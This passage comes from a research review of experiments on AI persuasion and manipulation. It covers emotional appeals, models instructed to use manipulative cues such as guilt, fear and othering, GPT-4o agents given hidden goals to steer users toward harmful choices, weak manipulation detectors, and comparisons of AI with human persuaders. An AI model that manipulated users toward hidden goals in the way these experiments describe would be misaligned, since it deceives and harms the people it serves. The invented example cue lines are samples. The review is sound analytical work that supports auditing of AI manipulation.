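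Even so, the result matters for how researchers define manipulation, because emotional text in this experiment made people reason somewhat worse while barely making the arguments more convincing. If manipulation is influence that weakens a person's reasoning, a test that measures only changes in opinion could miss much of it.

### Convincing to read, or able to change a mind

Both of these rewriting studies asked people how convincing an argument was, not whether it changed their minds. A resident can find a guilt letter powerful and still oppose the ambulance tax. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recorded people's positions before and after a debate with a model, and separately asked how persuasive the model had been.

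The study's 266 participants each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a single statement written by a model. Others debated with a standard chatbot or with one that had personal information about them. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved noticeably towards theirs. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information. The groups were small, so the study could have missed modest changes of opinion, such as the average change of about eight points in the much larger experiments on political issues.

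Exchanges in which participants described their own experiences were the most likely to come before a change of position, by either the participant or the chatbot. This doesn't show that the participants' stories caused the changes, or that a chatbot can persuade people by telling stories of its own. A parent who describes losing a child in a crowd may already be rethinking GPS trackers, and the chatbot may agree with the parent simply because models tend to accommodate their users. To test whether the stories have an effect, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some chatbots to ask for them. Deep canvassing, which does something similar, was the least effective strategy for changing opinions on political issues.

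### Testing emotion on simulated readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to simulate the audience, as several manipulation benchmarks do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether such simulated readers respond to arguments as people do. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters mark replies that change their minds with a delta (Δ).

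Researchers paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, then played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have changed their mind. Another model labelled the replies for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility.

The models agreed with the real posters only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. The largest gap was for replies that appealed to emotion alone, which had persuaded 41.67% of the human posters but persuaded the models only 24.34% of the time on average. An experimenter who tested emotional letters on simulated readers could therefore greatly underestimate how well they work.

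Of the 60 purely emotional replies, 25 were successful (41.67%, with a confidence interval from about 30% to 54%). They made up 1.0% of the 6,032 replies in the sample. Half of all the replies were successful because of the way Chen and colleagues paired them, so the purely emotional ones did somewhat worse than average, and 41.67% is not the rate at which emotional replies normally change minds on Reddit. People wrote these replies, so the gap may be different for emotional text written by a model.

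Simulated readers can also overestimate emotional replies. The models judged replies that combined emotion with credibility more persuasive than people did (49.08% against 42.86%), as they did replies that combined emotion, credibility and reason (65.93% against 57.08%). No single correction would fix both this error and their underestimate of purely emotional replies. A charity that used simulated readers to choose its letters might reject a purely emotional one that would have raised money, and expect too much from one in which a doctor makes the same plea.

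## Experiments on manipulative conversation

In conversation, a model can change tactics when a person hesitates, which it can't do in a letter. Three experiments tested how people respond when a model does this to pursue a goal they don't know about. People often moved towards the model's goal. But telling the model to be more manipulative made little difference, and the amount of manipulation in the text was a poor predictor of belief change.

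### How Google DeepMind ran its study

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of the three, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The third version of their paper corrects a data error, so some press accounts give different figures.

Each person did one of three tasks. In the policy task, people rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they rated their preference between two supplements, one of which was stronger but more likely to cause side effects. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements.

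Participants were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first talked with a model instructed to steer them towards one option and use manipulative cues. The second talked with a model instructed only to steer them towards one option. The third read information cards favouring one option, with no AI involved. Afterwards, everyone answered the opening question again.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. People who started out against the target position "flipped" if their answer crossed the midpoint. People who already leaned toward the target position, or had no preference, "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance toward it, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100.

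The study also asked people to act. They could sign a petition or ask to see a financial or health adviser, and they could donate bonus money, invest it or put it towards a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and investments weren't real, but participants thought they were risking or giving up real money.

### The eight cues

A language model checked every model reply in the policy task for eight manipulative cues. The examples below are invented and concern a tax to fund the ambulance service.

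| Cue | Example | Emotional? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If you oppose this, you are abandoning your neighbours." | Yes |
| Appeal to fear, by exaggerating or inventing a danger | "Without this tax, nobody here will survive a heart attack." | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | "The people against it only care about their second homes." | Often, through anger or contempt |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide tonight", when there is no deadline | Sometimes, through anxiety |
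| False promises | "Back the tax and your house will double in value." | Sometimes, through hope |
| Social conformity pressure | "Your whole street supports it. Do you want to be the odd one out?" | Sometimes, through fear of exclusion |
| Doubt about one's environment | "You can't trust what the local paper prints about the cost." | Not mainly |
| Doubt about one's own perception | "You are probably misremembering how long the ambulance took." | Not mainly |

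Fear, guilt and othering were the most frequent cues. The judge model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by academics, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline replies. Experts who reviewed a few of these cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance), and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance (−0.05). The judge can therefore detect blatant manipulation, but its counts of subtler cases are uncertain.

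### Results by domain

The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome and the odds ratio against the cards, with its 95% confidence interval. An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to use cues | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | | | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
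| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Donated bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| **Finance** | | | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
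| Asked for advice | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| **Health** | | | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Asked for advice | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
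| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The models changed beliefs more than actions. In finance, the model with cues nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds (d ≈ 0.7), but requests for advice rose by only about three percentage points. Even the rise in signatures may not show that the models made people more willing to act, because participants saw only the petition that matched their final view. A model that persuaded more people would therefore also collect more signatures.

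King reports that the AI was "least effective" on health topics, which is true relative to the cards. The health cards, which were reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. The model with cues strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance. The odds ratio is still far higher in finance, because the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of just 17%. Participants also found the health model less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the models in the other two tasks.

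When given only a goal, the health model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. This is a backfire only in the weaker sense, because every group received some persuasion.

Results also differed by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, people in India were more willing to commit to an action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. An evaluation that tests only Americans may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model affects people elsewhere.

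### More cues, similar outcomes

In the policy task, telling the model to use cues raised the share of replies containing a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed reliably between the two groups that talked with a model. Across all three tasks, the two groups differed reliably on only three of 12 outcomes, namely both belief measures in health and strengthened belief in finance.

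This suggests that using cues in three times as many replies added little persuasion, but it doesn't show that the cues added none. The share of people who flipped on policy was about 3.5 percentage points higher with the instruction, and the margin of error was about six points. The model with the instruction did at least as well as the model without it on all 12 outcomes. That pattern is consistent with a small benefit, although the outcomes aren't independent because the same people supplied several each.

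The contrast between the two groups was also modest, since about 70% of replies contained no cue even with the instruction. Because the instruction covered all eight cues together, a helpful one could have cancelled out a harmful one. In finance and health, where the instruction did make some difference, Akbulut and colleagues didn't count cues, so nobody knows whether the cues were responsible.

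The study has no group that talked with a model meant only to inform, so it can't show how much of the models' advantage over the cards came from manipulation rather than from conversation itself. In conversation, people can ask questions and get answers to their own doubts, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the strong results in finance.

### Fear and guilt went with less belief change

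Akbulut and colleagues then examined whether particular cues in the policy conversations were linked to outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly linked to signing or donating.

A correlation in this study can be statistically significant but very small. Each measure of belief draws on between 1,000 and 1,400 conversations, so a correlation of about 0.06 passes the usual 5% threshold, though it would explain less than half a percent of the variation in outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues corrected their main comparisons for multiple testing, but not these correlations. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which one or two would pass the threshold by chance.

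The bigger difficulty is that the model chose when to use each cue. It may use fear after gentler arguments have failed, and fear would then appear mostly in conversations with resistant people. The invented figures below show how this could distort the results, using 100 people who are open to persuasion and 100 who are resistant. Fear has no effect in this example, because 60% of the open people and 20% of the resistant ones change their minds whether or not the model uses it.

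| | Open people who changed | Resistant people who changed | Everyone who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used fear | 6 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Model didn't use fear | 54 of 90 | 12 of 60 | 66 of 150 (44%) |

Fear appears to reduce persuasion here, with a correlation of −0.14, but only because the model used it more on people who were hard to persuade. Doubt about one's environment could look more effective than it is for the opposite reason. Someone who already distrusts the newspapers may invite the model to criticise them, and may also be easier to win over on a policy that the newspapers support. The topic also matters, because some policies offer more obvious people to blame than others.

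It is still plausible that appealing to fear and guilt made the models somewhat less persuasive. People may see through exaggerated or invented dangers, and guilt appeals written by people have almost no effect on average when they blame the reader. An experimenter could test the effect of fear by waiting until a participant objects and then deciding at random whether the model's next reply appeals to fear.

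### A hidden goal, with and without psychological strategies

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to isolating the tactics. They gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each, in English or Chinese. About half the participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be a probable scam, cost more than the budget or come with an expensive subscription. The harmful ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

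Participants rated the four options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. A neutral agent tried to help the participants. A manipulative agent had a secret instruction to steer them towards one of the harmful options. A third agent had the same instruction plus a list of 11 strategies from the psychological literature, including guilt trips, charm, false urgency and "pleasure induction" (linking the harmful option with good feelings).

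The table shows how often people's preferred option changed for the worse or for the better. A change for the worse includes moving from one harmful option to another.

| Agent | Finance, worse | Finance, better | Emotional, worse | Emotional, better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

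The paper's abstract and table give different figures for two of the finance results. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because they match the effect sizes Sabour and colleagues report and add up to 100% when combined with the share of people who didn't change.

People made much worse decisions after talking with either manipulative agent than with the neutral one, but part of the gap comes from the neutral agent's good advice. In finance, the average rating of the best option rose by 1.0 on a 10-point scale after a conversation with the neutral agent and fell by 0.6 after one with the manipulative agent. The experiment had no group that decided without AI, so its results don't show how much harm the manipulation did by itself.

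The list of strategies had no measurable effect. Sabour and colleagues say in their discussion that it strengthened the manipulation in finance, but their tests don't support this. After the conversation, people making financial decisions rated the harmful option that the agent was promoting at 7.55 with strategies and 7.04 without. For emotional decisions, the ratings were 6.61 with strategies and 7.19 without. Neither difference was reliable. Each group made only about 115 decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in harmful choices.

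Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to do harm, but their simpler agent also knew the person's personality traits and was instructed to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o could have used charm or guilt without being given a list of strategies. The researchers report which strategies the agent with the list used but give no such count for the simpler agent, so the two may have behaved much alike.

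The experiment also provides little evidence about negative emotions. Pleasure induction accounted for 45.8% of replies about emotional decisions and guilt trips for only 5.1%. For financial decisions, the figures were 29.8% and 2.4%. As in the audits, the model mostly used pleasant tactics, which may work without people noticing. Only about one in ten people who discussed an emotional problem with a manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence.

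In finance, 11 of 38 people noticed something when the agent had the list of strategies, compared with 5 of 38 when it didn't. These numbers are too small to show that the strategies made people suspicious, but they are a reason to measure trust as well as choices. The participants had no known physical or mental illness, so the results don't show how the agents would affect more vulnerable users.

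### Manipulative text and belief change

A tool that detects manipulation in text would be much more useful if its scores predicted how far people's beliefs would move. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether such scores do so, using conversations with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign, and in some it had personal information about the user. For instance, a model with a harmful incentive might encourage a lonely person to depend on it, while one with a benign incentive would support the person's independence.

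Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the lonely user, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Most people's ratings changed very little, but a few changed a lot. The average change was 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero.

Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier papers on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. Three of the detectors sort conversations into two or three categories, and their correlations with the size of the belief change ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. Ratings of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness predicted it no better. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with it (0.137), explaining about 2% of the variation.

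These low correlations probably understate the detectors' accuracy a little. Shen and colleagues compared the detectors' scores with the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, so a 20-point shift away from what the model intended counts the same as a 20-point shift toward it. A detector could pick out conversations that push people in the intended direction and still score near zero on this test. The single slider question is also a noisy measure, which limits how well anything could predict the answers.

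Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict a person's final rating directly. Correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and adding the person's demographics and personality made no consistent difference. On average, GPT-4o predicted too little change (2.0 points) and Llama 3.1 70B predicted too much (6.1 points).

This is a smaller advance on the detectors than it appears. The predicting models were given each person's first rating, which is informative because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. They were also given the person's own replies, which may contain open agreement or refusal. Even GPT-4o's predictions were typically off by 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. With existing tools, an auditor could not reliably identify which conversations had changed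 someone's mind.

### What a score for text can establish

Some evaluations deliberately score only the text. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics, such as joining a terrorist group. The attempt itself matters here because a developer would want the model to refuse whether or not anyone would be convinced. Akbulut and colleagues similarly treat manipulative tactics as a harm regardless of the outcome. On either view, counting cues is a sensible way to test whether safety training works.

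The same count is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a developer trained the model in the policy task until its cue rate fell from 30.3% to 8.8%. A text-only score would show a 71% drop in manipulation, but if the experiment's results held, the share of opponents who changed sides would fall only from 49% to 46%. King writes that Google DeepMind's safety framework has a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm. Counting cues cannot show whether a model has reached that threshold.

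Scores from simulated conversations need even more caution. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models, the cue rate rose to 64.5% with the instruction and 22.3% without it. The researchers attributed the increase to differences in how real and simulated people converse. They could also give the model harsher instructions because no human would read the replies. Either way, an audit with simulated users may report more than twice as much manipulation as real users would encounter.

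Text-only scores can also miss manipulation that contains no obvious cue. An agent that praises a fitness tracker warmly and never mentions the subscription might pass a check for fear, guilt and false urgency. To catch it, an auditor would have to know the operator's goal for the agent and compare the agent's advice with what the user asked for.

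## Experiments that set models against human persuaders

A single text written by a model persuades about as well as one written by a person, or slightly better. In typed conversation, recent models are much more persuasive than even skilled people, apparently because they can supply far more information in the same time. Hardly any of this evidence concerns emotional appeals, and no experiment seems to have compared a model's guilt or fear appeal with a person's.

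### The pooled evidence

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. On average, AI was as persuasive as humans, though less effective at changing what people intended to do. The analysis is mainly of historical interest because the experiments covered virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and it came out in August 2023, too early to include much research on large language models.

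*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only experiments that directly compared a language model with human persuaders. Its seven studies, selected from 112 screened records, had 17,422 participants and provided 12 effect sizes. The average difference was almost zero (g = 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

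The results behind this average also differ widely between studies (I² = 76%). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a prediction interval of about −0.2 to 0.3, so in a new study a model could beat people or lose to them by as much as the average guilt appeal outperforms a neutral message.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain these differences by the type of model, the topic and whether the exchange was a single message or a conversation. None of the three made a reliable difference when tested alone. Together they explained 82% of the variation between studies, and single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49. But the combined analysis estimated six numbers from 12 effects, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit the data. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. No combination of model type and topic appeared in both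 formats, so the 0.49 depends on the assumption that the effects of the three factors add up.

The human messages were reportedly typically more vivid and personal, while the models relied more on analysis and information. If so, these studies mostly compared styles of persuasion and did not test whether people or models write better emotional appeals.

A newer estimate is higher. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out a whole meta-analysis. When tested on the same question, the system found 20 effects in eight studies, averaging 0.14 in favour of the models (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.23). The average was 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health, the topic of most fear appeals.

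This is weaker evidence than the human analysis. One of the eight studies measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. The system's question also allowed any "non-LLM" control, which is broader than a human-written message. Taherinezhad and colleagues argue that the two averages, 0.02 and 0.14, agree because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too wide here, since the average effect of a guilt appeal is only 0.19, and 0.02 means no advantage while 0.14 means a small one.

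### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on persuasion in conversation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

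The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders came from increasingly qualified groups. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to persuade strangers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

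The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them. Both are in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
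| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A lack of financial incentives doesn't explain the human results. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary people won prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus based on how well they did compared with the AI.

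Coaching helped little. The tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. In the statistical model that gives the AI a 4.1-point lead over coached debaters, its lead over the same group before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6, so the gap narrowed somewhat but did not close.

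Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, because averages could hide a few exceptional individuals. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Each person held few conversations, so the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, no more than would be expected by chance.

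### Which participants the AI's lead covered

Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. The AI reliably outperformed human persuaders in 45 of them, mostly by about 3 to 10 points.

Only people's initial agreement with the position and their knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of the lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable (the 25th and 75th percentiles of initial agreement). Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more).

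These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show which people are easiest to persuade. Suppose a human persuader moves one group by 2 points and another by 10, and the AI moves them by 8 and 16. The AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, though the second is much easier to persuade. The participants had also volunteered for paid online studies, and people who avoid such conversations may respond differently.

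### What happened at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test how much these differences in length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

The slowed AI lost its lead and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points. The unrestricted AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points.

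The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer reliable.

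This makes information the most likely source of the AI's lead, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Shorter, slower messages leave out more than facts. Participants rated how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they also rated how well the AI understood them about 7 points lower. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

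The chat rules also favoured the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to stop the persuaders from using AI, but a real campaigner would have a file of ready-made answers.

Human persuaders lose most of this disadvantage when they write a fundraising letter. The ambulance service's fundraiser can spend a week on one page, and the recipient never sees how long it took. The AI's lead in conversation is therefore weak evidence that it would write a better letter.

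### Information, not emotion

In the three experiments on attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to supply information, because that strategy had worked best in the earlier political experiments. The results therefore do not show that AI makes better emotional appeals than people do.

The human persuaders could use any approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. The AI beat them by 6.0 points in these conversations, which were no more persuasive than the ones in which people relied on facts. An information-heavy AI can therefore beat people who use a more personal style. These data cannot show whether an AI that used a personal style would also beat them.

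The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead, so some of its effect lasted, but keeping opinions changed would probably take more than one conversation.

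### What the fundraising conversations contained

The fourth experiment measured donations, which are closer to the usual purpose of a guilt or empathy appeal. For about ten minutes, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, or discussed a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

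Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person (confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6), and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is uncertain. The difference of 14.7 pence is more dependable (11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave also gave more.

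The AI was instructed to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, so its advantage does not show that it was better at arousing pity or guilt. For the ambulance service, following that instruction would mean explaining what equipment $20 buys rather than describing a father's heart attack. This approach resembles the response-efficacy statement of a fear appeal, without the threat that normally comes first.

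A conversation can still be emotional when the model is instructed to give facts. A fact about what a donation does for a hungry child can be moving, and the model may have added emotional appeals of its own. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that Hackenburg and colleagues asked about, including arousing emotion and making them anticipate regret. But the largest differences were for making concrete plans to give (15.0 points), building up commitments step by step (12.6) and explaining the impact of a donation (10.3).

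These ratings are weak evidence about what the AI wrote, since people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about the persuader highly. Counting the appeals in the text would be better, but Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example transcripts from the project. They withhold the rest because they contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

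The canvassers also had to type instead of speaking as they normally do, and a voice or a face may matter more for an emotional request than for a policy argument. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

### Charity posts with emotional language on both sides

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that come closest to a fair comparison of emotional appeals by models and humans. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote social media posts asking for donations to real cancer charities. Both had a 280-character limit and were invited to use emotionally engaging language but avoid false claims.

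Each participant saw six posts, three by the model and three by people, and divided a bonus of 10 cents among themselves and the six charities. Across participants, each charity appeared with both kinds of post, so a charity's popularity couldn't give either side an advantage. Participants didn't know who had written each post.

The first experiment had 658 participants, and its human writers were 16 students and researchers trained in behavioural science. The second had 642 participants and reused the model's posts from the first, but its human writers were 164 members of the public, who competed for $10 prizes awarded to the posts that raised the most.

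| | 658 participants, trained writers | 642 participants, paid lay writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the bonus per model post | 14.2% (SD 19.1) | 13.3% (SD 23.6) |
| Average share of the bonus per human post | 12.7% (SD 18.4) | 10.5% (SD 20.8) |
| Total for three model posts | 4.3 cents | 4.0 cents |
| Total for three human posts | 3.8 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Difference per post, in d | 0.08 | 0.13 |

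The model's posts raised about 12% more than the trained writers' posts and 27% more than the lay writers' posts. Both differences were small but statistically significant. The lead over the lay writers may be larger simply because they wrote worse posts, despite the prizes.

The experiments show which posts people favoured when all six competed for the same 10 cents, so giving more to one charity left less for the others or for the participant. No group saw only human posts or no posts at all, so the experiments can't show whether the model's writing increased total giving. The 12% and 27% figures therefore don't tell us how much more charities would raise if they all switched to AI.

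Participants' ratings of the posts exaggerated the model's lead in donations. In the first experiment, they rated its posts at 5.09 for persuasiveness on a 7-point scale and the human posts at 4.84. That gap (d of about 0.16) was twice the standardized difference in donations. Studies that measure only how convincing a message seems may overstate how much money AI would raise.

Caffier and colleagues also found that the model's posts were much more positive in tone than the human posts (d above 1 in both experiments) and used more moral words, but did not differ reliably in negative tone. This matches the audits, in which models used more warmth than threat. If emotion gave the model its advantage, it was probably pleasant emotion rather than fear or guilt.

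The model's small advantage may have had nothing to do with emotion. Its posts also had longer words, a more varied vocabulary and a more formal style, and nobody varied these features separately. The human writers were not professional fundraisers, and a specialist might have matched the model.

Each participant saw three posts of each kind: one addressed to people of their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, one deliberately addressed to a different audience, and one generic. Matching the post to the reader raised donations in the second experiment but not in the first. Readers found the model's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones, which is a backfire in the weaker sense. A charity with unreliable data about its donors would do better to send everyone the same generic appeal.

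### Single messages by political consultants

Another single-text experiment used stronger human opponents, professional political consultants. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages by either GPT-4 or the consultants on deportation, vaccine mandates and rigged elections. GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when they argued for a position and by 2.4 when they argued against it.

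GPT-4's lead over the consultants came almost entirely from right-leaning messages, such as those in favour of deportation. On left-leaning messages the two were about equal. Perhaps the consultants were better at arguing for left-leaning positions, in which case the result reflects the choice of experts more than GPT-4's ability. Telling the model to write as a supporter of the reader's party made no reliable difference overall.

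The experiment wasn't about emotion, but like the charity posts, it supports the conclusion that the model's lead is small when both sides write one fixed text.

### Model and human effects on one scale

Comparing these results with the averages for human appeals means converting them to d, which requires standard deviations. Caffier and colleagues report these, so their results are simple to convert. The experiments with debaters and canvassers report their main results as shifts without standard deviations, so converting them takes some estimation.

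For donations, the confidence interval gives a usable estimate. The AI's lead of 14.7 has an interval 6.8 wide, which implies a standard error of 6.8 ÷ 3.92, or about 1.73. With 1,528 people in the AI group and 1,019 in the canvassers' group:

SD ≈ 1.73 ÷ √(1/1,528 + 1/1,019) ≈ 43

The same calculation for the comparisons with the neutral chat gives standard deviations of 40 and 41. These figures are approximate because the published intervals come from a statistical model that adjusts for people's earlier attitudes and for differences between canvassers. But the standard deviation of a score between 0 and 100 can't exceed 50, so the AI's lead over the canvassers must be at least 0.29 standard deviations, and it is probably around 0.35.

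This method doesn't work for attitudes, because d is calculated using the spread of people's ratings, and adjusting for their first rating removes much of that spread. The table therefore assumes a standard deviation between 25 and 35 points. The AI's shift of 12.9 points gives a d of 0.52 if the standard deviation is 25 and 0.37 if it is 35.

| Comparison | Format | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
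| Human fear appeals against no message, a neutral message or a milder appeal | Mostly single messages | 0.29 |
| Human guilt appeals against a neutral message | Mostly single messages | 0.19 |
| AI against neutral chat, attitudes | Conversation | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Human persuaders against neutral chat, attitudes | Conversation | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| AI against neutral chat, donations | Conversation | 0.43 to 0.53 |
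| Canvassers against neutral chat, donations | Conversation | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| GPT-4 against political consultants, attitudes | Single message | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| GPT-4.5 against human writers, donations | Single post | 0.08 and 0.13 |
| Models against humans, Hölbling and colleagues | Both | 0.02 |

It would be wrong, for several reasons, to conclude from the table that AI is nearly twice as persuasive as a human fear appeal and more than twice as persuasive as a guilt appeal.

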